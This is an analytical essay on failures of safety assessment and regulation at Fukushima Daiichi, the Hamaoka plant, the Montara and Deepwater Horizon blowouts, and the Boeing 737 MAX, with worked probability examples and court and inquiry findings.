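A plant's design basis is the set of events it must withstand safely, such as an earthquake of a given strength or a flood of a given height. Engineers call anything worse "beyond design basis". An event may be beyond the design basis because it is extremely rare or because the designers underestimated it, so the label does not mean that the event is unlikely.

To protect against floods, engineers prefer a "dry site", where all the equipment important to safety stands above the highest flood in the design basis. The natural ground at Fukushima Daiichi was 30 to 35 metres high. According to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 study by the International Atomic Energy Agency, TEPCO dug away more than 20 metres of it, mainly because pumping seawater up to a higher plant would have cost more. TEPCO put Units 1 to 4 at 10 metres and the seawater cooling pumps at 4 metres,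 so the site was dry only if the tsunami estimate was right.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height at the plant | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Water level at a nearby port during the 1960 Chilean tsunami | 3.1 m | Adopted as the design basis, and still in the licence in 2011 |
| 2002 | Method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m | Raised seawater pumps |
| 2008 | Government earthquake assessment of 2002 | Up to 15.7 m | Further study |
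| 2008–09 | Model of a tsunami in the year 869 | 8.7–9.2 m | Further study |
| 2009 | Civil engineers' method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m | Raised seawater pumps |

The low estimates all assumed no great earthquake in the stretch of the Japan Trench facing Fukushima. The civil engineers' method did not place one there because historical records showed none. TEPCO left that stretch out of all 145 simulations it ran in 2002.

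The records covered only a few hundred years. If they covered 400, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 3/400 a year, so the lack of any recorded great earthquake off Fukushima was compatible with one every 133 years on average. According to the IAEA, a nuclear plant should allow for events that recur about once in 10,000 years. To rule out anything more frequent from records alone, TEPCO would have needed 30,000 years of them.

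The government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion had dropped this premise in 2002, when it judged that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench. It did not supply a model of the resulting wave, so in 2008 TEPCO's engineers took a model of the wave from an 1896 earthquake farther north and moved it opposite the plant, which produced the figure of 15.7 metres.

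### What TEPCO did with the estimate

TEPCO's managers doubted the earthquake model. In 2009 the electricity companies asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review it, and in August 2010 TEPCO set up a working group on tsunami defences. Neither had led to any protection against the higher wave by March 2011.

TEPCO had some support for its doubts. In 2007 a disaster council in the Cabinet Office had decided not to plan for a great earthquake off Fukushima, because none had happened there before. Other companies also used the civil engineers' method, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because NAIIC, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament, found that electricity companies had been improperly involved in settling the method and that the regulator had adopted it without checking its validity.

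TEPCO had also tried a probabilistic calculation in 2006, which put the chance of a tsunami above 10 metres at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. The IAEA reports that TEPCO did not regard this estimate as the real frequency. NAIIC's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) accuses TEPCO of both using a biased calculation to dismiss the danger and arguing that such calculations were too uncertain to act on.

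A doubtful model can still justify action. Suppose TEPCO had given the government's model only a 20% chance of being right, and that, if it was right, such a wave would reach the plant once in 500 years. These figures are invented. The chance of a flood in any year is then at least

0.2 × 1/500 = 1 in 2,500,

which is 40 times the higher of TEPCO's 2006 figures. More study might have shown that the model was wrong, but the plant was exposed while the study went on.

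### One flood and every backup

The earthquake cut the plant's outside power. The three running reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel still gave off heat, and the cooling systems needed electricity. Emergency diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later the tsunami flooded generators, seawater pumps and the equipment that distributed power. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost their direct-current supply, which ran the instruments, so operators worked by torchlight without knowing the state of the reactors. TEPCO had written its emergency manual on the assumption that they could read the instruments.

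A second generator helps if the first fails to start, but it does not help if water reaches both. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in ten years, and each of its two generators fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the reactor loses all alternating current at a rate of

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000 years.

Now add a flood that disables everything once in 1,000 years. The total is about 1 in 1,000, roughly 100 times higher. A third generator in the same basement would hardly change it. (These figures are also invented.)

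Japanese plans for severe accidents covered internal causes such as operator error but not earthquakes or tsunamis. The IAEA adds that most safety assessments of sites with several reactors counted shared equipment as an extra backup. This relied on the assumption that only one reactor would be in trouble, but several were in trouble at once at Fukushima Daiichi.

NAIIC did not accept that the tsunami was the only cause of the accident. It thought the earthquake might have caused a small coolant leak in Unit 1, and that one generator there might have stopped before the water arrived. It could not inspect the equipment, so it left both questions open.

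### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery. The regulator may depend on the industry for expertise, share its belief that the technology is safe, or answer to officials who want the industry to grow. Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

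NAIIC concluded from specific conduct that NISA had been captured by the industry it regulated. NISA told the operators that they need not plan for a long loss of all power, then asked them to write the justification. NAIIC had to use its legal powers to get the evidence. When the authorities moved towards regulating severe-accident measures in 2010, the industry's federation lobbied to slow them down. Companies feared that new rules would help people sue them or would force them to modify plants already in operation.

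TEPCO also moved its deadline for a seismic safety review from June 2009 to January 2016 without permission, and NISA did not stop it. TEPCO had learned that many parts needed strengthening, but it had strengthened none in Units 1 to 3 when the earthquake struck. NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching ground level could cut all power at the plant. It published nothing about its tsunami evaluations and kept no records of them, so outsiders could not challenge the agency.

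Weak law is a partial alternative explanation. According to Japanese reports to the IAEA, the regulator had no authority to change the design basis of a licensed plant. That would explain why the 3.1-metre figure stayed in the licence, but not why NISA asked companies to write NISA's reasons on its behalf. The two explanations also overlap, because the industry had lobbied against stronger rules.

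In his preface, NAIIC's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. He thought other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same, but two other plants on the same coast are evidence against this.

### Onagawa and Tokai No. 2

Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant is about 120 kilometres north of Fukushima Daiichi. Its first design tsunami, in 1970, was only 2 to 3 metres, lower than TEPCO's, but the company built the plant on ground at 14.8 metres. Later estimates rose to 9.1 metres and then 13.6 metres, both still below the level of the site. The 2011 tsunami reached 13.8 metres, one metre below the original ground level.

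Onagawa's engineers therefore began with a bad forecast and a large margin. They also had a more obvious reason for caution than TEPCO did. The V-shaped inlets on their coast amplify waves, and the region had a record of very high tsunamis, whereas TEPCO's coast was straight and its recorded tsunamis were low.

At Tokai No. 2, south of Fukushima, the civil engineers' method gave a tsunami height of 4.9 metres. In 2007 Ibaraki Prefecture published a different tsunami scenario, which raised the figure to 5.7 metres. The plant's owner, Japan Atomic Power Company, responded by raising the wall around the seawater pumps. The 2011 tsunami there was 5.4 metres, between the two estimates.

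TEPCO applied the same prefecture's scenario to Fukushima Daiichi and got 4.7 metres, less than it had already allowed for, so it reasonably did nothing about that scenario. Japan Atomic Power also had an easier job, since it needed less than an extra metre of protection around one group of pumps. Even so, its example shows that a Japanese company could act on an estimate from outside the industry's standard method without waiting for the method to change.

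### Whether anyone could have foreseen and prevented it

Hindsight tends to make events seem more foreseeable than they were, but the 15.7-metre estimate existed nearly three years before the flood. Defenders of TEPCO argue that the estimate was provisional and that a wall designed for it might not have held.

The 2008 calculation supports the argument about the wall, because it put the water at 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site but at only 8.4 to 9.3 metres in front of Units 1 to 4, below the level of the ground. TEPCO might have built a high wall at the southern end and little in front of the reactors, where the real tsunami was about 13 metres. TEPCO pointed out after the accident that several source areas had ruptured together over about 500 kilometres. The earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0 and released about 16 times the energy of the magnitude 8.2 event in the government's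 model. Waves from different parts of the rupture reached the plant almost together, which nobody had modelled, so the close match between 15.7 and 15.5 metres is partly a coincidence.

This is a weaker defence for not taking cheaper measures. Shareholders who sued TEPCO's former executives argued that the company could have put an emergency power source on higher ground, according to the Taipei Times (2025). TEPCO had made buildings watertight at its neighbouring plant, Fukushima Daini, after the 2002 estimate. At Fukushima Daiichi, one air-cooled generator at Unit 6 did not depend on the seawater pumps and kept working, and Units 5 and 6 avoided core damage. The generator was not the only reason, since those two units also stood three metres higher than Units 1 to 4 and were already shut down for inspection.

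Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the executives are liable. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen. It found the government's 2002 assessment "scientifically credible" and the tsunami foreseeable, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The Tokyo High Court overturned that judgment on 6 June 2025. MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports that the High Court held that the assessment did not give managers enough basis to act and that the predictions were not "pressing data". The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

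Three months earlier, on 5 March 2025, the Supreme Court had found two former executives, Ichiro Takeguro and Sakae Muto, not guilty of manslaughter, according to *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, a report by the anti-nuclear group CNIC.

Claims against the state have depended more on whether regulation would have prevented the accident. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the government was not liable, and lower courts have followed it. On 2 September 2026 the Osaka District Court rejected evacuees' claims against the state because it found that regulating TEPCO would hardly have averted the accident (张, 2026, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*). It ordered TEPCO to pay some of them about 90 million yen in total, and the plaintiffs plan to appeal.

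The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026) reports that TEPCO also settled with another group of evacuees in August. Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports that the company lost again at the Sendai High Court on 16 October. These payments do not show whether TEPCO could have foreseen the tsunami, because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator compensate victims even if it was not at fault.

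The High Court's test suits a decision about whether to hold individuals liable for an enormous sum, but it is too demanding for a safety assessment. If a prediction must be "pressing" before anyone acts, engineers must in effect prove danger, as Thiokol's engineers had to before Challenger's launch. NAIIC wanted managers to act on any risk they could not rule out, even if scientists had not confirmed the details. Taken literally, this rule would have no limit, but it is reasonable for a precaution like moving a generator uphill.

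### The new regulator and Hamaoka

Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in 2012. NAIIC had asked for a regulator independent of the operators, politicians and the bodies that promote nuclear power. It also wanted published minutes and a strict "no-return rule" to stop staff from going back to the organisations they came from. Under the new system, owners must bring old plants up to new safety standards.

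The NRA's review of the Hamaoka plant, about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, tested the new arrangements. Scientists expect a great earthquake in the area. The plant's owner, Chubu Electric, applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors, and had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might face. The company told the NRA that it had generated 20 sets of simulated seismic waves under different conditions and chosen the one closest to the average.

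Its staff had in fact chosen a wave first, then picked 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Nuclear Engineering International reports that a contractor had selected favourable data from more than 1,000 candidates, and sometimes from nearly 30,000. An outside committee of lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments.

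An invented example shows why this is hard to detect. Suppose the strengths of 1,000 simulated waves form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. A random sample of 20 will average close to 100. But about 67 of the waves will be weaker than 85, so a company can choose a wave of 85 and easily find 19 more scattered evenly around it. A reviewer who checks those 20 will find that the company followed its stated rule. To catch the trick, the reviewer has to see all 1,000 waves or choose the sample.

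The NRA did not detect the fraud, and in 2023 it broadly approved Chubu Electric's estimate of the strongest shaking. It learned of the fraud in February 2025 from a whistleblower who used the reporting system set up under the reactor regulation law, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric’s Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* (2026). The NRA questioned the company from May. Chubu Electric confirmed the misconduct in December and disclosed it on 5 January 2026. The NRA had kept the case quiet until then, partly to protect the whistleblower.

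Chubu Electric's senior managers could have stopped the falsification earlier. The committee found that it began no later than 2012 and that managers dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The committee did not link the president or chairman directly to the manipulation. But top management had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team over the slow review, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026).

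Once it knew, the NRA acted differently from NISA, suspending the review and inspecting the company's headquarters. In July its chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said he suspected a cover-up because the company had overwritten data after the investigation, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026). The company seems to have deceived the NRA, which is a different problem from regulatory capture. Rules on independence do little to prevent such deception if inspectors rely on data that the applicant has selected.

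In September 2026 Chubu Electric's president and chairman announced their resignations, and the company said it would withdraw its applications to restart both reactors. It submitted an improvement plan to the industry minister on 26 November and announced disciplinary action against seven former executives, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). It still intends to reapply.

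## Montara and Deepwater Horizon: offshore drilling with and without safety cases

On 21 August 2009 a well blew out in the Montara field, about 250 kilometres off the north-west coast of Australia, which required safety cases. All 69 people on the rig got away safely, but the well leaked oil and gas for 74 days. On 20 April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. The United States did not require safety cases, and some American officials and oil executives then wanted to copy the safety case system, although Montara had just exposed a gap in it.

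### How the Montara well lost its barriers

To close off a well, a crew lines it with steel pipe, called casing, and pumps cement to the bottom to keep oil and gas out. Good practice also requires a second barrier in case the cement leaks.

PTTEP Australasia, Montara's Thai-owned operator, cemented the casing of its H1 well on 7 March 2009. According to David Borthwick's Montara Commission of Inquiry (2010), valves in the casing failed and fluid rushed in unexpectedly. The crew then pumped in too much fluid, which probably spoiled the cement. The daily drilling report recorded these problems, but senior staff did not understand what they meant. Nobody carried out the pressure test that PTTEP's own standards required.

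PTTEP planned to leave the well for some months with two metal caps as backup. On an internal form, the company estimated that using one of these caps instead of a cement plug would save US$50,000. If a blowout costs US$300 million (an invented figure), using the cap is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a blowout by less than 1 in 6,000. PTTEP had no basis for believing the added risk was that small, since the manufacturer told the inquiry that it had not designed the caps to stop a blowout.

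Workers fitted the smaller cap without testing it. They never fitted the larger one, which went back to Darwin by ship without anyone noticing. When the rig returned in August, the crew found that the larger cap was missing and the threads it would have covered had corroded, so they took off the smaller cap to clean them. PTTEP's well construction manager decided not to put the smaller cap back, and the rig moved on to other work.

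The well blew out 15 hours later. The equipment that might have closed it was over a neighbouring well, and there was no time to move it back. PTTEP brought another rig from Singapore to drill a relief well, which took five attempts to hit a pipe 244 millimetres wide about 2.6 kilometres below the seabed.

### What the accepted safety case covered

The National Offshore Petroleum Safety Authority (NOPSA) accepted safety cases, but the Northern Territory's Department of Resources approved the plans for the well. The Montara Commission of Inquiry examined how each document dealt with the danger of a blowout.

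| Document | Who submitted it | Who approved it | Treatment of the well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case for the rig, revised for Montara | Atlas Drilling, the rig operator | NOPSA | Left direction of well work to PTTEP and gave no specific rules for barriers |
| Well operations management plan | PTTEP's predecessor, Coogee Resources | Northern Territory | Included standards that required tested barriers |
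| Drilling programme of July 2009 | PTTEP | Northern Territory | Left H1 open with one barrier for at least 36 hours |
| Environment plans | PTTEP | Northern Territory | Covered waste and discharges but not a large blowout |

The revised safety case made PTTEP responsible for the "day to day direction of work associated with the well" and Atlas responsible for safety on the rig "during routine operations". This left unclear whether Atlas had to agree before PTTEP removed a cap. Both companies accepted that Atlas's manager on the rig had overall responsibility for its safety, yet he took no part in the decision to remove the cap. Borthwick called the confusion over roles one of the most significant indirect causes of the blowout. He wanted both companies to sign off every safety-critical step.

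The safety case was more useful once the well had failed. Atlas followed its emergency procedures, and everyone left the rig within about 45 minutes of the blowout. Borthwick commended both companies for this. The people on the rig therefore had a tested way to escape a blowout, but they relied on the Northern Territory to check that PTTEP was preventing one.

### Well control between two regulators

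A written agreement between NOPSA and the Territory made the Territory responsible for drilling programmes and well plans, but NOPSA was also expected, under a schedule to the agreement, to review safety issues in well integrity and well control. In practice both treated wells as the Territory's job. NOPSA had inspected the rig four times since August 2007 without looking at how PTTEP controlled its wells.

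Western Australia's transport department complained that NOPSA had defined its role too narrowly, given that well integrity is part of safety. Borthwick was more forgiving, because the regulations on wells had no provision for sending well plans to NOPSA. The complaint was still partly justified, because a safety case that relies on someone else to prevent blowouts should state what it assumes they will do. A sentence such as "the well will always have two tested barriers" would have given NOPSA's inspectors something to check.

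The Territory's department had only one employee, an engineer, with the technical skills to assess a well plan. The official who approved plans mostly endorsed the engineer's recommendations. The department gave preliminary approval for the caps in 30 minutes, although it had no real experience with them. It approved the July drilling programme six days after PTTEP submitted it. Regulators in Victoria and Western Australia told the inquiry that they would probably have refused it. The Territory budgeted about $0.9 million a year for petroleum regulation, or 40% of what it collected from the industry in a typical year.

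Borthwick nevertheless concluded that PTTEP would probably have prevented the blowout if it had followed its approved procedures. The resources minister, quoted by Scoop, took this as support for the regime, which he called "good" and "effective". That is too generous, because a regulator has to allow for operators who break their promises, and the Territory made no serious attempt to check whether PTTEP was keeping its own. The penalties were also weak. The maximum fine for continuing to work on a well with an uncontrolled hazard was $5,500, which would pay for 8 to 16 minutes on a rig that cost $500,000 to $1 million a day.

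Until 2004, Australia had fixed engineering rules for wells, similar to the American ones. They required companies to pressure-test the cement, report suspected faults and close wells with cement plugs. The government then replaced them with the general standard of "good oilfield practice". Borthwick supported regulation by goals but thought the government had moved too far from fixed rules. He recommended a few firm minimum requirements, including two tested barriers at all times wherever practicable.

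### What the single regulator changed

NOPSA asked the inquiry for a change in the law on well integrity, as Offshore reported. Borthwick went further and proposed one independent regulator for safety, wells and the environment, with no role in promoting the industry. According to the Australian Government (2017), ministers carried this out by giving NOPSA responsibility for wells in April 2011 and for the environment in January 2012, when it became NOPSEMA. A separate body took over administering licences.

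Companies still write a safety case and a well plan separately, but one regulator, NOPSEMA, now reads both. Since 2016 a company has had to show in its well plan that its controls reduce risk to ALARP, which it must also show in its safety case. NOPSEMA also advises companies to submit a diagram of the barriers in every well. The diagram would help only if somebody compared it with the well. If PTTEP had drawn one from its plans in April 2009, it would have included the cap that was missing from the well.

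Borthwick proposed that companies send a special report and get written approval before removing any barrier. The government accepted this only in part, and Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog by the former American offshore regulator Elmer Danenberger, criticised that decision.

When it remade the safety regulations, the Australian Government (2024) tied revisions of a safety case more closely to the loss or removal of a control that the case identifies as critical. A company that leaves a control out of its safety case therefore avoids this duty to revise the case when it removes that control. The new wording might not have applied to the removal of the last cap on H1, for example, because the rig's safety case had not dealt with individual barriers.

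Montara now has a different operator, Jadestone. In September 2025, NOPSEMA ordered permanent repairs to a hull there, with independent verification, according to Energy News Bulletin.

### Deepwater Horizon under fixed rules

BP was preparing to leave its Macondo well when the Deepwater Horizon, which Transocean owned, exploded. To test the cement, the crew had lowered the pressure inside the well and watched for signs that oil or gas was pushing in. Pressure built up again in the drill pipe, one such sign, but the people in charge explained it away and accepted the test. The cement may also have been weak. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) found that any foamed cement left at the bottom of the casing would have been less able to withstand the test.

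The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling in the United States, relied mainly on prescriptive rules, as the National Academies noted. It also collected the government's revenue from offshore oil, so delaying drilling could conflict with that task. The Northern Territory had a similar conflict because the department that regulated the industry also promoted it.

Transocean could have written a safety case for its own use, but no American regulator had to examine or accept one before the rig started drilling. Macondo therefore cannot show how well a safety case works when a regulator enforces it.

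The two accidents also show the limits of fixed rules. Australia's old requirement for a pressure test would have helped at Montara if the Territory had enforced it, because nobody did the test. At Macondo the crew did a test but misread it. To prevent that, BP would have had to decide beforehand which readings meant failure and who could stop the work. A good safety case might have included these decisions, but Montara's was far less detailed.

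### The American debate

The presidential commission on the oil spill proposed combining the two approaches. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reprints its recommendations. The commission wanted fixed standards at least as strict as those of other oil-producing countries, and a risk-based approach for each facility, "similar to the 'safety case' approach in the North Sea". It found that federal rules did not address many of the particular dangers of deep water.

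One of its co-chairs, William Reilly, supported the change partly because the fatality rate in the Gulf was five times that of the North Sea, according to Offshore Engineer's *Safety case may be in store for US*. Some companies liked the British system too. John Crum, an executive at the oil company Apache, told the Los Angeles Times that it left an operator with no excuse "because you're the one who wrote the plan" (*U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety*, 2010).

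The law professor Rena Steinzor opposed the idea. In *Lessons from the North Sea*, Steinzor (2011) described safety cases as plans for a single facility that typically run to several hundred pages. A regulator needs skilled staff to judge whether a plan is adequate, and the American agency was weak and underfunded. Britain also keeps the plans confidential, so journalists, environmental groups and most workers cannot check them. She told the British magazine Hazards that "secret plans" had no place in American regulation. She preferred to require the best available failsafe technology and to train workers to use it.

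Montara supports her point about weak regulators. The Territory received the daily report that recorded the bad cement job, and more than six months after the blowout its engineer still could not explain it. But a weak regulator is no better at enforcing fixed rules, as the Minerals Management Service showed. NOPSA's investigators impressed Borthwick with their understanding of wells, which suggests that a competent safety case regulator could have overseen the well properly if the law had clearly given it that task.

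The case for publishing safety cases is strong, because Borthwick needed compulsory powers to establish what PTTEP had done. Some details of a rig's defences may need to stay confidential, but this does not justify withholding the entire argument from the people who work on the rig.

Steinzor also objected to letting companies calculate how many deaths are acceptable. Defenders reply that British regulators have moved away from such calculations and increasingly accept good industry practice as proof that a risk is ALARP. This answer depends on how good industry practice is. The presidential commission found that the American Petroleum Institute's safety standards tended towards the "lowest common denominator", according to Scientific American's *Safety First*. The institute was also the industry's main lobbyist. If American regulators had accepted its standards as proof of ALARP, safety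 cases might have changed little.

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins explained the system to American readers in *Explaining “Safety Case”*, noting that many Australian jurisdictions had adopted it for hazardous industries. Other supporters argued that safety cases are not self-regulation, because they need some fixed rules and an effective regulator. Steinzor and the commission both wanted a stronger regulator. The commission wanted to move drilling safety to a new independent agency, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon spill commission waivers on self regulation* attacked the commission for endorsing safety cases, but it also called for a better-funded regulator in a different agency. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether that regulator should use safety cases or stricter fixed rules.

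### What the United States adopted

The government broke up the Minerals Management Service and separated safety enforcement from leasing and revenue collection, but it kept all three functions within the Department of the Interior. It also required offshore operators to have a Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS). *The Role of the Regulator* (Weaver, 2014) describes SEMS as meant to mimic many principles of the North Sea's safety cases. An operator must identify its hazards, control changes to its equipment and procedures, train its workers and arrange audits.

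Unlike a safety case, a SEMS programme does not need the regulator's acceptance before work begins. This means an understaffed agency does not have to judge hundreds of long arguments, but outsiders might not examine a company's reasoning closely until there is an audit or an accident.

The commission's safety case proposal appeared again in the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023), a review of reforms in the Gulf. Thirteen years after the blowout, American offshore operators were still working under SEMS and prescriptive rules.

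## Boeing 737 MAX: safety assessment delegated to the manufacturer

American aviation, like American offshore drilling, does not use formal safety cases. A manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that its aircraft complies with the rules, partly through safety assessments of the aircraft's systems. For the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing's engineers wrote these assessments, and other Boeing employees approved most of them on the FAA's behalf. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on the two aircraft died.

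### Why the aircraft needed MCAS

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft in response. Boeing chose instead to put larger engines on the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The 737's design dated from 1967 and kept the aircraft low to the ground, because passengers then often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage by hand. The existing engines hung only 17 inches (43 cm) above the ground, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher up.

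This changed how the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. The MAX tended to pitch up further when it was already nose-high. In a steep, fast turn, the control column also slackened, although FAA rules required a smooth response.

Boeing considered small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that read the angle of attack from a sensor near the nose. When the reading was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

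Boeing had already used MCAS on the KC-46, a military refuelling tanker, and its engineers cited this as one reason not to treat the software as new. The House committee's comparison of the two versions shows that this reason was weak.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as certified |
|---|---|---|
| Angle sensors in use | At least two | One |
| Activation | Once | Repeatedly |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited, so easier to counteract | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement each time |
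| How pilots stopped it | Pulled back on the column | Followed the procedure for a runaway stabiliser |

### The hazard category

The FAA sorts failures into four categories: minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. The category determines how rare a failure must be and how much protection the design needs. A catastrophic failure would be expected to kill several people, and under FAA guidance the breakdown of a single part should never cause one.

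Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation during an extreme manoeuvre as hazardous, so its probability could be no higher than one in 10 million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, explains that Boeing combined two probabilities to meet this limit. It put the chance that the aircraft would be in that unusual part of its flying range at one in 1,000, so the system itself could fail as often as one time in 10,000:

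1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million.

The review team objected that the first figure was meant for choosing test flights, not for this kind of calculation. The figure also doesn't cover a broken sensor, which can trigger MCAS in ordinary flight. Boeing rated that case as even less severe, "major", because it expected pilots to cope.

The rating was therefore sound only if the assumption about pilots was. A major failure is allowed to happen about once in 100,000 flying hours, whereas the usual limit for a catastrophic one is once in a billion. If one crew in 100 responded too slowly to save the aircraft (an invented figure), a failure at the limit for "major" would cause a crash once in 10 million hours, 100 times the limit for catastrophic failures.

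### Four seconds to respond

Boeing assumed that pilots would take an unwanted MCAS activation for a runaway stabiliser, a fault they trained for, and would respond within four seconds: one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. A pilot who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees, because MCAS needed only about nine seconds to get there.

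The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support these response times. They came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The three-second figure went back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots more closely. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took much longer to respond, even to events they expected.

In a 2012 simulator session, one Boeing test pilot dealt with the failure in about four seconds, with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked whether Boeing should raise the hazard category, since not every pilot would recognise the problem quickly enough. One failure in two pilots was a strong reason to test more, though two are too few to estimate how often crews would fail. Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between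 2015 and 2018 and, as far as the House committee could discover, never told the FAA.

The simulator tests also left out most of what a pilot would see and hear. Besides triggering MCAS, a faulty angle sensor sets off a stall warning and disturbs the speed and altitude readings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, pointed this out in September 2019. It recommended that the FAA make Boeing reassess the MAX with all the alerts that could accompany such a failure, and improve the design, procedures and training for pilots who respond differently than Boeing assumed.

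### One sensor and a stronger push

The MAX had two angle-of-attack (AOA) sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. These sensors stick out from the fuselage, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked by email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures". Six months later, when another engineer raised the issue of faulty readings, a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, although it had no such protection.

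MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, which took about two seconds. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any software version after the high-speed-only one.

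Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the existing assessment therefore covered the new version. A stabiliser does have more effect in faster air, but one that has moved 2.5 degrees at low speed stays there as the aircraft dives and accelerates, unless someone moves it back.

MCAS could also activate repeatedly, but Boeing concluded that several activations were no worse than one because it assumed the crew would undo each before the next. In June 2016 a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft (set the stabiliser so that the aircraft flew steadily). An engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, "other than the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and end up badly out of trim. Those at a meeting two days later decided against a redesign to deal with false sensor readings.

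### What happened on the two aircraft

The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor that gave false high readings. On the next flight MCAS pushed the nose down, and the crew recovered only after a third pilot travelling in the cockpit told them to cut power to the stabiliser motor. The captain reported several warnings after landing but did not mention cutting the power. The next morning's crew had no third pilot and did not know MCAS existed. It activated more than 20 times before they lost control.

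On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left sensor began to give false readings just after take-off, and MCAS activated four times in six minutes. This crew did cut the power, but then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, which becomes harder to turn as speed increases. They could not turn it far enough, and MCAS pushed the nose down again after they restored the power.

The NTSB compared the two accident flights with the earlier Lion Air flight that landed safely. The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed, so even the successful recovery was evidence against Boeing's safety assessment.

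### Approval by Boeing's own employees

The FAA lets large manufacturers approve parts of their own designs under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. Boeing pays the employees who do this work, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they judge whether a design complies. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's ODA unit. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, and was responsible for all of Boeing's airliners.

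The FAA at first delegated about 40% of the certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans. It kept the two safety assessments most relevant to MCAS until the last months before certification, then delegated them too. In December 2016 it accepted the stabiliser assessment and delegated approval of it to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the flight computer assessment because it needed corrections, but also delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the aircraft two months later.

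The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This is plausible, but FAA engineers would have needed better documentation. Boeing had spread its description of MCAS across several documents and had not updated the safety assessment after the redesign. Boeing replied that it had told the FAA many times about the wider speed range, and that FAA staff had seen the new version in test flights. Both accounts can be true, because people at the FAA could have known that MCAS had changed without anyone there reassessing what would happen if it failed.

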